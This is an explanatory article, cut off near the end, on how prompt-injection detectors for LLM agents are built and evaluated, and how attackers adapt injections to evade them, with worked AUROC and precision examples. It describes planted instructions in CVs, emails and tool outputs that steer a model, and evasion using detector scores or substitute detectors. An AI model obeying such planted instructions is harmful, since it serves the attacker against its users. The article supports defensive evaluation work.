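# How well prompt-injection detectors hold up when attackers adapt to them

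## What an injection detector does and what it means to adapt to one

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. An attacker plants text in something the model will read, such as an email, a web page or the output of another program, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. The attack exploits the fact that the operator's rules, the user's request and the contents of a fetched document all reach the model as one run of text. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, trace the weakness to the lack of any formal way for a model to tell instructions from data. A prompt-injection detector is a separate classifier, or a second model, that judges whether a text contains an injection. A detector whose verdict is used to block text is a filter.

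In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions that override the ones the application's designer gave the model. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, defines an indirect injection as one in which the attacker modifies an outside source that the system will take in while it runs. The attacker never needs to talk to the model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, 2023) described indirect injection when most people assumed that only the user could prompt a model, and demonstrated it against Bing's chat.

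*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives an example in which an employer asks a model to summarize a job candidate's strengths and weaknesses from a CV. The system can trust the request because it comes from the employer, but the candidate wrote the CV and slipped an instruction in among the education and experience, telling the model to call this candidate the best fit for the post. If the model complies, the employer will read a recommendation written by the candidate.

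The harm there is slight because the model only writes a summary. The same trick can do more harm to an agent, a language model that acts through tools such as email search or bank transfers. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) cites EchoLeak, a real vulnerability in which a poisoned email extracted sensitive data without direct user interaction.

### Where the detector sits

An agent works in a loop. It calls a tool, adds the tool's output to the text it has read so far, and decides on the next step. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) studies an arrangement in which a detector sits between the tool and the agent and screens every output before the agent reads it. If the detector flags an output, the system drops it or stops the task and asks a human. The attacker controls part of what some tool returns, such as the description of a calendar event, a product review or a table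 cell, but cannot change the user's request, the agent or the detector. Operators like this arrangement because it requires no change to the agent or its model.

Two public benchmarks supply much of the test material. AgentDojo simulates workplaces with email, a bank, a travel agency and a chat system, where an agent works through 97 user tasks and 629 security cases over data that may contain injections. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) introduces BIPIA, which plants instructions for 250 attacker goals in the material of five applications: emails, web pages, tables, articles to be summarised and answers about code. Both benchmarks were built to test whether models obey injections, and the AgentDojo paper also tests several defences, including a detector.

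### One text on its way through

Liu traces how a detector handles a harmless text from AgentDojo's banking environment. In one task, the agent has to change a user's password and settle a bill. After the change, the password tool returns a one-line confirmation, which goes to PIGuard, a text classifier with 184 million parameters. PIGuard receives only the confirmation, not the user's request, and computes the probability that it is an injection. This probability is the suspicion score, and for the confirmation it is 1.00. The filter blocks texts that score above a threshold, by default 0.5, so it blocks the confirmation and the task fails even though there was no attack.

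A detector scores a text, then reaches a verdict by comparing the score with a threshold that the operator can change. With two classes, a threshold of 0.5 picks whichever class is more probable. *PromptShield* (2025) criticizes this rule for treating false alarms and missed attacks as equally important, which they are not for most operators. No useful threshold would let the password confirmation through, however, because one high enough to pass a score of 1.00 would pass practically everything else too.

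Some detectors accept only 512 tokens (word pieces) at a time. For one of these, Meta's Prompt Guard classifier, Liu follows the developer's instructions and splits a long output into segments, then uses the highest segment score as the score for the whole output.

### The main kinds of detector

The most common kind of detector is a small fine-tuned classifier, such as PIGuard, Prompt Guard or the detector from the security company Protect AI. Developers take a compact language model from the BERT family, which already represents ordinary text well, and train it further on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that these products differ somewhat in size and training data but are built the same way. Another variant needs less computation to train because it leaves the language model unchanged and trains only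 a simple classifier on the numerical vectors the model produces. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) include this variant in *WAInjectBench*, where they test detectors for web-browsing agents.

A general-purpose language model can also serve as the judge. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's account of its own work, describes asking a model whether a prompt contains an injection and comparing the probabilities of the answers "yes" and "no". Liu turns the same comparison into a suspicion score and also gives the judge the user's request, so that it can compare the instructions in the text with what the user asked for. Google's paper points out that the judge has to read the untrusted text, so an injection in that text may steer the judge.

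Other detectors rely less on a text's wording than on its effect on a model. Known-answer detection gives a model the suspect text and asks it to repeat a secret string; if the string is missing from the output, the text has probably diverted the model. DataSentinel fine-tunes a model for this test. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one, and treats a tool call that occurs in both runs as a sign that the data, not the user's request, prompted it. *BASIS* (2026) applies probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal signals, to the model's attention patterns as it processes the input.

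### Four outcomes and three rates

Whatever the kind, a detector with a threshold can do only four things with a text, two of them wrong. Liu's main AgentDojo test set has 585 harmless outputs and 432 injected ones. At the default threshold PIGuard flagged 20.0% of the harmless outputs and 73.1% of the injected ones, which works out at these counts:

| | Injected output | Harmless output |
|---|---|---|
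| **Flagged** | 316 (true positives) | 117 (false positives) |
| **Passed** | 116 (false negatives) | 468 (true negatives) |

The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of attacks that the detector flags:

TPR = true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 316 / 432 ≈ 73%

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that it flags:

FPR = false positives / (false positives + true negatives) = 117 / 585 = 20%

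Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are attacks:

Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 316 / 433 ≈ 73%

Precision and TPR match here by coincidence. Each of the two rates is calculated from one column of the table, but precision uses both columns, so it depends on how many attacks the test set contains. If there had been a tenth as many injected outputs and both rates had stayed the same, precision would have dropped to about 21%.

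A false negative lets the injection through to the agent, but the model may still ignore the planted instruction. The attack success rate is therefore different from the detector's miss rate, because it counts attacks that achieve their goal against the detector and model together. The potential harm to the user depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only read and summarise can mislead the user, while one that can send email or move money can do so on the attacker's behalf.

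One false positive is enough to stop a user's task, so even a low false positive rate per output can stop many tasks. Liu found that PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo outputs recorded with no attack present, which would have stopped 59.8% of tasks. Liu and colleagues make the same point about web pages. Their combination of text detectors had a false positive rate of 2.48% on single comments and issue reports, but a page in their data held 6.7 such segments on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a page is 1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.7, or about 15.5%. Debenedetti and colleagues ran Protect AI's classifier over every tool output in AgentDojo and also reported too many false positives and a significant loss of useful work.

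Many false alarms come from vocabulary. *InjecGuard* (2024), the paper behind PIGuard, tested detectors on harmless texts containing words typical of attacks, and the then-current Prompt Guard let through fewer than 1% of them. The paper calls this over-defence and presents a model trained to avoid it, which let through 87%. The password confirmation contains no instruction, yet the same line of detector still gave it the highest possible score, which shows how narrow the improvement was.

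### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is a text fixed before the test. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes static attacks as templates that use no feedback from the deployed defence, and adaptive attacks as procedures that revise the injection based on the outcome of each attempt. An attacker can also adapt by studying the defence beforehand, and NIST uses the term "adaptive" for attacks that draw on this knowledge of the protections in place. Here, an attack counts as adaptive if the attacker revised it based on either the detector's design or its responses.

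Researchers use the word "adaptive" for attacks that involve very different amounts of effort. One attack that Debenedetti and colleagues call adaptive picks the most effective of four ready-made phrasings for each task. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning, automated search and a competition with more than 500 human participants to attack particular defences. A claim that a detector withstands adaptive attacks therefore means little unless the reader knows which attacks were used.

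Adaptation is harder than it may sound because the revised text must receive a low suspicion score and still make the model do what the attacker wants. Anyone can write a sentence that a detector passes, so a test that counted every such sentence as a successful evasion would prove nothing. In the table above, adaptation changes only the column of injected texts. The harmless texts stay the same, so the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold does too. Liu, who tests only static attacks, likewise says that the detection rates are upper bounds on the rates against an adaptive attacker, but that the false-positive results hold for any attacker.

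Static tests are still common because they take little effort to run, anyone can repeat them, and they make it easy to compare two detectors on the same texts. They are less trustworthy as evidence of robustness because, as Debenedetti and colleagues note, it is extremely easy to build a weak defence that stops any one specific attack.

### What the attacker can see

How far an attacker can adapt depends on what the system returns after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access, which apply to both detectors and the models they protect. The bottom row of the table adds an attacker who gets no response.

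| Access to the detector | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|
| Full access (white-box) | The detector's parameters, its internal states, and how the score responds to changes in the text |
| Scores only | The suspicion score of each text submitted |
| Verdict only | Whether each text was blocked or passed |
| Nothing | No response; only general knowledge of how such detectors work |

Full access is common in much of this field. Most of the detectors in Liu's study are free to download, some after accepting a licence, so an attacker who knows or guesses which one a company uses can examine a copy. Commercial detectors such as Google's Model Armor are closed. A hosted service may return a confidence score with each answer or only a label. A score is more useful to an attacker because it shows whether a revision brought a blocked text closer to passing, which a label alone does not.

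An outsider who plants text in a web page may learn even less. If the agent does nothing unusual, the attacker cannot tell whether the detector blocked the text, the model ignored it, or the agent never opened the page. Such an attacker can develop an attack against a substitute detector and hope it also works on the real one. NIST notes that attacks researchers develop on models with public weights sometimes transfer to closed systems, so an attacker at the "nothing" level can still be a threat.

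The attacker's access determines how informative the feedback from each query is. The query budget, the number of tries the attacker is allowed against the system under test, limits how much feedback they can collect. Budgets vary widely. By Nasr and colleagues' count, GCG, a standard method that uses a model's gradients to optimise an attack, makes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to produce a 20-token suffix. They place no tight limit on computation in their own tests because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. That is the right policy for finding out whether a detector can fail, but it doesn't show how often one would fail against an attacker who gets five attempts at a live system and sees only whether an email was sent.

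### The puzzle

A good detector can give nearly every injection in a fixed set of attacks a higher score than nearly every harmless text. When the attacks are adapted to it, the same detector may rank a random injection above a random harmless text only about half the time, which is no better than chance. The two tests use the same detector parameters and the same harmless texts, and differ only in the attacks.

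A detector can lose most of its ability to rank attacks above harmless text even when no attacker has adapted to it. Liu and colleagues measured AUROC, the probability that a random attack outscores a random harmless text, for the threshold-based detectors in their web-agent tests. The values fell between 0.52 and 0.61, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, though nobody had tuned the attacks to those detectors. By default, the benchmark's detectors that needed training had learned from material other than attacks on web agents. A low score alone therefore doesn't show whether attackers adapted to a detector or used a kind of attack it had not encountered before.

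## How AUROC and average precision summarise a detector

At a threshold of 0.5, PIGuard has a true-positive rate of 73.1% and a false-positive rate of 20.0% on AgentDojo. A different threshold would give different rates, so comparing two detectors at their default settings is partly a comparison of the defaults. To avoid this, researchers summarise how a detector ranks texts, which doesn't depend on the threshold, in a single number, usually AUROC or average precision (AP).

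### Sweeping the threshold

Suppose a detector has scored ten texts. The four attacks received 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30, and the six harmless texts received 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. With the threshold above 0.95 the detector flags nothing. Each time the threshold drops past a score, one more text joins the flagged ones:

| Threshold just below | Newly flagged text | TPR (recall) | FPR | Precision |
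|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | attack | 1/4 | 0 | 1/1 |
| 0.90 | attack | 2/4 | 0 | 2/2 |
| 0.70 | harmless | 2/4 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| 0.60 | attack | 3/4 | 1/6 | 3/4 |
| 0.40 | harmless | 3/4 | 2/6 | 3/5 |
| 0.30 | attack | 4/4 | 2/6 | 4/6 |
| 0.20 | harmless | 4/4 | 3/6 | 4/7 |
| 0.10 | harmless | 4/4 | 4/6 | 4/8 |
| 0.05 | harmless | 4/4 | 5/6 | 4/9 |
| 0.02 | harmless | 4/4 | 6/6 | 4/10 |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots TPR on the vertical axis against FPR on the horizontal axis. It starts at the bottom left and, as the threshold falls, moves up for each attack flagged and right for each harmless text flagged, until it reaches the top right, where the detector flags everything. A perfect detector's curve runs straight up the left side and then along the top.

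The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, so the best point is the top right. In this example, precision falls to 2/3 when the detector flags the harmless text at 0.70, rises to 3/4 when it flags the next attack, and once it flags every text, ends at 4/10, the share of attacks in the test set.

A detector's ROC and precision-recall curves contain the same information. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) proves that, on a fixed test set, each point on one curve matches exactly one point on the other, except where recall is zero. It also proves that if one detector's ROC curve is nowhere below another's, the same is true of their precision-recall curves. AUROC and average precision, which each reduce a curve to a single number, can rank two detectors differently when the detectors' curves cross.

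Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, call measures taken over the whole curve threshold-free because they can be computed without picking a threshold. Computing them does require scores, however. A detector that returns only a verdict yields one point, and the rest of the curve has to be approximated by a straight line from that point to each corner.

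### AUROC

AUROC is the area under the ROC curve. In the example, this area divides into six slices of width 1/6, one for each harmless text, with heights 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The total area is 5.25/6 = 0.875.

Counting pairs gives the same answer:

AUROC = P(attack score > harmless score) + ½ P(tie)

Four attacks and six harmless texts make 24 pairs of one attack and one harmless text. The attacks scored 0.95 and 0.90 each outscore all six harmless texts, the attack at 0.60 outscores five, and the one at 0.30 outscores four. The attack scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. Davis and Goadrich note that AUROC is the same as the older Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney statistic.

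Ties can noticeably affect AUROC. If the harmless text at 0.70 had instead scored 0.60, the same as one of the attacks, that pair would count half and AUROC would be 21.5/24, about 0.896. A detector that reports only verdicts produces many ties, because all texts with the same verdict are scored equally, and its AUROC is (1 + TPR − FPR)/2. PIGuard's default verdicts alone would give an AUROC of 0.766 on Liu's test set.

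*Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) also interprets AUROC as the average true-positive rate when every false-positive rate counts equally. The true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 80% therefore counts as much as the one at 1%, though nobody would run a filter that blocks 80% of harmless texts.

### What 0.5 and lower values mean

A detector that scores at random gets an AUROC of about 0.5, and one that gives every text the same score gets exactly 0.5, because every pair is a tie. The ROC curve of a detector that cannot separate the classes runs along the diagonal.

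An AUROC of 0.5 does not prove that a detector's scores are useless. Imagine a different detector that scores two of the four attacks above all six harmless texts and the other two below all of them. It scores the attack higher in 12 of the 24 pairs, so its AUROC is 0.5, yet a threshold set between the top two attacks and the harmless texts would catch half the attacks with no false alarms. The ROC curve makes this easy to see.

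When AUROC is below 0.5, harmless texts tend to score higher than attacks, and at 0 every harmless text scores higher than every attack. Hand points out that reversing the predictions turns a value below 0.5 into one above it, so 0.2 becomes 0.8. This does little to help the operator of an injection filter, who would need labelled attacks to discover that the order had reversed. A reversed detector would also let through the attacks that the original one caught.

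An AUROC slightly above or below 0.5 is usually noise. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports results for five detectors that score the record of a finished agent session. All five were trained on one benchmark, and their AUROCs on AgentDojo sessions were between 0.473 and 0.520. The lowest is nominally worse than chance, but its 95% interval runs from 0.427 to 0.512. All five intervals include 0.5, so the results give no reason to think that any detector had learned to score hijacked sessions lower than normal ones.

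### Average precision

Average precision summarises the precision-recall curve. It multiplies the precision at each threshold by the step in recall since the previous one, and adds up the products:

AP = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × Pₖ

Here Rₖ and Pₖ are recall and precision at the k-th threshold. Recall moves only when the threshold passes an attack, so in the example the sum has four terms, each with a step of 1/4:

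AP = ¼ × (1 + 1 + 3/4 + 4/6) ≈ 0.854

Unlike AUROC, average precision has a chance level that depends on the share of positives in the test set. Saito and Rehmsmeier show that a random classifier's precision-recall curve lies at that share, so the chance level is about 0.4 in the example and would be 0.09 with one attack for every ten harmless texts.

Many papers report AP under the name AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Others compute AUPRC by joining the measured points with straight lines, which can greatly overstate the area. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 433 positives, 56,164 negatives and one measured point, at recall 0.02 and precision 1. Straight lines from that point give an area of 0.50, while the correct interpolation gives 0.031 and the step sum above gives just under 0.03.

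### Ten times as many harmless texts

If each harmless text appeared ten times, the test set would hold four attacks and 60 harmless texts. The detector and the score it gives each text would not change.

AUROC has not changed either. The attack scores higher than the harmless text in 210 of the 240 pairs, so AUROC is still 0.875. But lowering the threshold now flags ten harmless texts wherever it used to flag one. At a threshold of 0.60, the detector flags three attacks and ten harmless texts, so precision is 3/13. At 0.30, precision is 4/24.

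AP = ¼ × (1 + 1 + 3/13 + 4/24) ≈ 0.60

AP depends on prevalence, the share of attacks among all the texts screened, but AUROC does not. If one paper reports an AP of 0.85 and another reports 0.60, their detectors may be equally good but tested on sets with different proportions of attacks. This can make AP scores for injection detectors hard to compare. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or misbehaving agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. None of the eleven evaluations varied that share.

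AUROC depends on which harmless texts are in the test set, but not on how many there are. Copying the harmless texts tenfold leaves it unchanged only because the mix of texts stays the same. When Abbasi and colleagues added failed attacks to the negatives in their AgentDojo test, one detector's AUROC rose from 0.473 to 0.626 because it scored failed attacks lower than ordinary sessions.

### Calibrated average precision

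The dependence on prevalence is awkward for anyone who follows a detector over time. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, note that the share of positives can change tenfold from one day to the next in some applications, which moves AP even if the classifier performs exactly as before. Their remedy is to fix a reference prevalence π₀ and compute precision as though the test set had that share of attacks. If π is the actual share in the test set, calibrated precision is

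P꜀ = TP / (TP + k × FP), where k = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. The factor k makes each false positive count for more or less than one. Calibrated AP is the AP sum with P꜀ in place of precision.

In the 64-text set, π is 1/16. Setting π₀ to 0.4, the prevalence of attacks in the original ten texts, gives k = 0.1. The ten copies of each harmless text then count as one again, and AP returns to 0.854. The correction also works in the other direction, from a test set where attacks are common to a deployment where they are rare.

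An older way to do this is to discard examples at random until the ratio is right, then average the results over many draws. On a set of card payments with 0.17% fraud, Siblini and colleagues found that their formula gave very nearly the same values without the repeated sampling. Discarding examples also makes the estimate less certain. When Abbasi and colleagues subsampled attacks in an earlier version of their study, the uncertainty interval for one detector at 2% prevalence was 2.46 times as wide as with the formula.

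Abbasi and colleagues used calibrated AP to test how useful detectors with a respectable AUROC are when attacks are rare. They used 831 simulated agent sessions with attacks and 825 without. Two of the detectors below are simple statistical models. One uses behavioural features such as session length, and the other also uses counts of the tools used. The third, AlignmentCheck, gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions, and prompts it to judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user never set.

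| Detector | AUROC | AP at 1% attacks | AP at 2% | AP at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.156 | 0.232 | 0.523 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 0.048 | 0.089 | 0.338 |
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.098 | 0.152 | 0.403 |
| Random scores | 0.500 | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.102 |

The same AUROC of 0.879 corresponds to an AP of 0.523 or 0.156, depending on how common attacks are. In each column, all the detectors do far better than random scoring would, but none comes close to 1.

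The choice of reference prevalence, π₀, affects which detector ranks highest. Siblini and colleagues compared how different measures ranked 30 models on each of more than 600 datasets. The measures largely agreed on the roughly balanced datasets, which made up most of the collection, but often disagreed on four datasets with under 1% positives. On those four, setting π₀ to 0.5 made the calibrated measures rank models more like AUROC than like ordinary AP. They advise keeping π₀ close to the prevalence of the task.

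Calibration does not make up for a test set with too few harmless texts. If we recalculate AP for the ten-text example at a prevalence of 1%, k is 66 and AP is about 0.52. AP can never fall below 0.5, however rare the attacks, because no harmless text in the set outscores the top two attacks. But the set has only six harmless texts, and a threshold with a true false-positive rate of 10% would flag none of six more often than not. Abbasi and colleagues stopped at 1% for a similar reason, because their pool of sessions was too small to support anything lower.

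### The dispute over rare positives

Davis and Goadrich made the classic case for precision-recall curves. On a cancer-detection dataset with few positives, two algorithms had similar ROC curves that looked close to ideal, but their precision-recall curves showed that one was clearly better and that there was still plenty of room for improvement. With so many negatives, a large change in the number of false positives barely changes the false-positive rate, but it changes precision a lot because precision compares false positives with true positives.

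They also showed that a ranking with a higher AUROC can have a smaller area under the precision-recall curve. In a constructed example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, one ranking has an AUROC of 0.813 and a precision-recall area of 0.514, because it puts over half the positives near the top. The other has an AUROC of 0.875 and a precision-recall area of 0.038. Similarly, in the table above, AlignmentCheck has a higher AUROC than the behaviour-only model but a lower AP at every prevalence.

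Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that readers of an ROC plot may overrate a classifier when positives are rare. In their example, precision falls from 0.6 to 0.33 as positives become rarer, but the classifier's point on the ROC plot does not move. Precision predicts what fraction of a detector's alarms will be real, but only if attacks are as common in the test set as in deployment. This is unlikely when attacks make up 16% to 86% of the test set.

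McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the common belief that rare positives alone are a reason to prefer AUPRC. They rewrite both measures as averages over the attacks, using the false-positive rate at the threshold just low enough to flag each attack. AUROC is 1 minus the plain average of those rates. In the ten-text example the rates are 0, 0, 1/6 and 2/6, which average 0.125 and give 0.875 again. To get AUPRC, one divides each rate by the share of all texts flagged at that threshold, averages the results, multiplies that average by the share of harmless texts, and subtracts the product from 1. The division gives false positives more weight at high scores, where the detector flags few texts.

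AUROC and AP can rise by different amounts when a detector improves. Swapping the scores of the harmless text at 0.70 and the attack at 0.60, so that the attack ranks higher, raises AUROC by 1/24, or 0.042, and AP by 0.063. Swapping the harmless text at 0.40 and the attack at 0.30 instead raises AUROC by the same 0.042 but AP by only 0.033. McDermott and colleagues prove in general that correcting any adjacent pair in the wrong order raises AUROC by the same amount, but raises AUPRC more when the pair's scores are higher.

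They conclude that the choice of metric should depend on which mistakes do more harm. AUPRC suits cases where false positives are a serious problem and only the top-scoring items matter, such as picking molecules for expensive laboratory tests. AUROC suits comparisons with no particular use in mind, and screening where a missed case is the worse error. They also warn that AUPRC favours groups in which positives are more common. In their simulations with one group at 5% positives and another at 1%, selecting models by AUPRC mainly improved the ranking in the 5% group, and in one set-up it worsened the ranking in the 1% group. A developer who tuned an injection detector by AP could likewise neglect attacks in calendar entries if most of the attacks in the test set came by email.

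McDermott and colleagues searched over 1.5 million papers and found 424 that called the area under the precision-recall curve the better summary. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support. Davis and Goadrich were cited for the claim 144 times, but they had recommended the curve itself and never claimed that the area under it was the better summary.

Another objection, from Hand, is that comparing detectors by AUROC applies different assumptions to each about how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. Suppose each user sets the threshold that minimises their own losses, given the relative harm of the two errors in their application. Hand shows that AUROC amounts to an average of those losses over all the values this relative harm might take, but with weights that come from the detector's own distribution of scores. The relative harm depends on the application and not on the detector,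 so Hand proposes the H measure, which uses the same weights for every detector.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the problem comes from Hand's assumption that users choose the best threshold. If the threshold is instead the score of a randomly chosen text, and every balance of costs and class sizes is equally likely, the expected loss is (1 − AUROC)/2 + 1/4 for any classifier. AUROC then measures expected loss, but only for users who choose thresholds at random in this way. Their other point is stronger: Hand's argument does not affect AUROC as the probability that a positive outranks a negative. A report on an injection detector should present AUROC as that probability, not as a measure of the losses an operator can expect.

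AP is the better measure of an injection filter's usefulness, provided that researchers calibrate it to a plausible prevalence and state which one they used. A missed attack may do serious harm, and McDermott and colleagues' rule favours AUROC in such cases. But the rule assumes that the operator will respond by setting a low threshold, and if a filter screens every tool output, a very low threshold would block much of the agent's work. The mistakes that matter for such a filter are therefore near the top of the ranking, where AP puts most weight. AUROC is more convenient for checking whether a new set of attacks ranks lower overall, because it does not depend on how many attacks the researchers collected.

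### Partial AUROC

Partial AUROC is a compromise that measures only the left end of the ROC curve. It is the area under the curve between two false-positive rates, usually 0 and some small limit β. *A novel estimator for the two-way partial AUC* expresses this area as a probability too, the chance that a random harmless text is among the highest-scoring share β of harmless texts and that a random attack outscores it. Harmless texts that any detector ranks low no longer contribute.

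A detector could catch no attacks at false-positive rates between 0 and 1% and still have a full AUROC of 0.99, because that range contributes at most 0.01 to the total.

The raw area is hard to interpret because its maximum is β, not 1. *pROC*, which describes a program for analysing ROC curves, gives a standardisation due to McClish:

standardised partial AUROC = ½ × (1 + (area − min) / (max − min))

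The min is the area under the diagonal, β²/2, and max is the area for a perfect detector, β. The result is 0.5 for a detector whose curve follows the diagonal and 1 for a perfect one. In the ten-text example, setting β to 1/6 allows one false alarm among the six harmless texts. The area is then 1/6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.083, and the standardised value is about 0.73. The detector's full AUROC is 0.875, so its ranking is weaker in the part of the curve an operator would use.

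Partial AUROC depends on an arbitrary limit β, and it leaves out some of the harmless texts while keeping all the attacks. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* reports a criticism of this asymmetry. It also describes a study by McClish in which comparing ROC curves over a range and at a single point led to different conclusions from the same data. The study compared how well CT scans were read with and without the patient's history. The two curves differed significantly at a false-positive rate of exactly 10%, but not over the range from 0 to 10%.

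### The missing threshold

An operator cannot use AUROC, AP or partial AUROC to choose a threshold. At the common default of 0.5, the example detector catches three of the four attacks and raises one false alarm. If all ten scores were halved, the highest would be 0.475, and the detector would catch none of the attacks at the same threshold. All three metrics would stay the same, because the order of the texts would not change.

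For this reason, Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, separately assess how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless prompts and how well it decides what to block when false positives must stay rare. They warn that a detector whose scores do not match real frequencies can rank attacks well on average and still leave many of them below a cautious threshold. An operator has to set such a threshold on the harmless texts, by choosing a false-positive rate they can accept, such as 1%, and then check how many attacks the detector still catches.

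## From a ranking to a working threshold when attacks are rare

If an operator sets a filter's threshold to block 1% of harmless texts, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 might catch three quarters of the attacks or none of them. AUROC summarizes the whole ROC curve, but a filter uses only the part with few false positives. The detection rate there depends on how the detector's scores are distributed for attacks and for harmless texts. The share of alerts that are real attacks also depends on how rare attacks are.

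### Two bell curves

A simple model links AUROC to the rates at a working threshold. It assumes that the scores of harmless texts follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the scores of attacks follow one of the same width with mean d. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) describes a more general version, which allows unequal widths, as by far the most frequently used parametric model in the field. Raw scores between 0 and 1 can't follow a bell curve exactly, but rescaling them without changing their order leaves the ROC curve unchanged, so the model only requires that some such rescaling turns both distributions into bell curves.

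To get AUROC, subtract the score of a random harmless text from the score of a random attack. The difference also follows a bell curve, with mean d and standard deviation √2, so the chance that it is positive is

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

To get the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate α, put the threshold at z, the point that a share α of harmless scores exceed. For α = 1%, z is 2.33, and for 0.1% it is 3.09. The share of attacks above that point is

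TPR = Φ(d − z)

which is the equal-width ROC curve that *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images* derives. These are the values for several distances:

| Distance d | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.760 | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 37% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 75% | 46% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% | 82% |

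At a 1% false-positive rate, this detector misses almost two thirds of the attacks, despite its AUROC of 0.921. Small differences near the top of the AUROC scale also matter a lot. Going from d = 3 to d = 4 adds only 0.015 to AUROC but cuts the share of missed attacks at a 0.1% false-positive rate from 54% to 18%.

### Long tails

At a 1% false-positive rate, the threshold depends entirely on the highest-scoring 1% of harmless texts. If the harmless scores have a long upper tail, the operator has to set the threshold higher, and more attacks fall below it.

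For curves of unequal width, the √2 in the AUROC formula becomes a term that depends on both widths. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) proves the general form:

AUROC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the attack scores, and μ₀ and σ₀ are those of the harmless scores. Suppose the harmless curve is twice as wide as the attack curve, and the means are far enough apart to keep AUROC at 0.983. The true-positive rate is then 54% at 1% FPR and under 8% at 0.1% FPR, compared with 75% and 46% when the curves are equally wide. If the attack curve is twice as wide as the harmless curve and AUROC is still 0.983, the rates are 89% and 80%.

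A small share of harmless texts that resemble attacks can also greatly reduce how many attacks a detector catches at a low false-positive rate. Suppose that 2% of the harmless texts in the equal-width model with d = 3 score just as attacks do. These might be security bulletins, or manuals that quote injections. AUROC falls only slightly, from 0.983 to 0.973, but any threshold now flags the same share of these lookalikes as of the attacks. Flagging 5% of the lookalikes is enough to produce a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so the detector can catch only 5% of the attacks at that rate. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it catches 45%.

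Results from *PromptShield* show how far real detectors can stray from the equal-width model. They cover six language models of different sizes, all trained on the same mixture of harmless prompts and injections and tested on about 24,000 texts from other datasets. The fourth column below gives the equal-width model's prediction from each AUROC.

| Base model | Parameters | AUROC | Predicted TPR at 1% FPR | Measured TPR at 1% FPR |
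|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-small | 61 million | 0.942 | 46% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 0.960 | 56% | 67.3% |
| FLAN-T5-base | 223 million | 0.971 | 64% | 70.7% |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 184 million | 0.976 | 68% | 43.2% |
| FLAN-T5-large | 751 million | 0.985 | 77% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 0.998 | 96% | 94.8% |

The smallest model catches about a sixth as many attacks as the bell curves predict, as would happen if some harmless texts scored as high as typical attacks. Two of the other models catch more than predicted, so AUROC is a poor guide to detection at low FPRs but doesn't consistently overstate it. FLAN-T5-large has a higher AUROC than FLAN-T5-base but catches fewer attacks at 1% FPR. At 0.05% FPR, the large model catches more, 35.7% compared with 20.8%.

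No threshold below the maximum score gave the DeBERTa model a false-positive rate of 0.05%, so *PromptShield* recorded its true-positive rate at that level as zero. If too many harmless texts share the top score, an operator cannot separate them from attacks by raising the threshold.

### Reporting the rate at a chosen threshold

Researchers increasingly report the true-positive rate at one or more low false-positive rates, either alongside AUROC or instead of it. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argued for this practice in machine-learning privacy. In a membership inference attack, the attacker uses a detector to try to tell whether a particular example was in a model's training data. A false positive is an example wrongly identified as training data.

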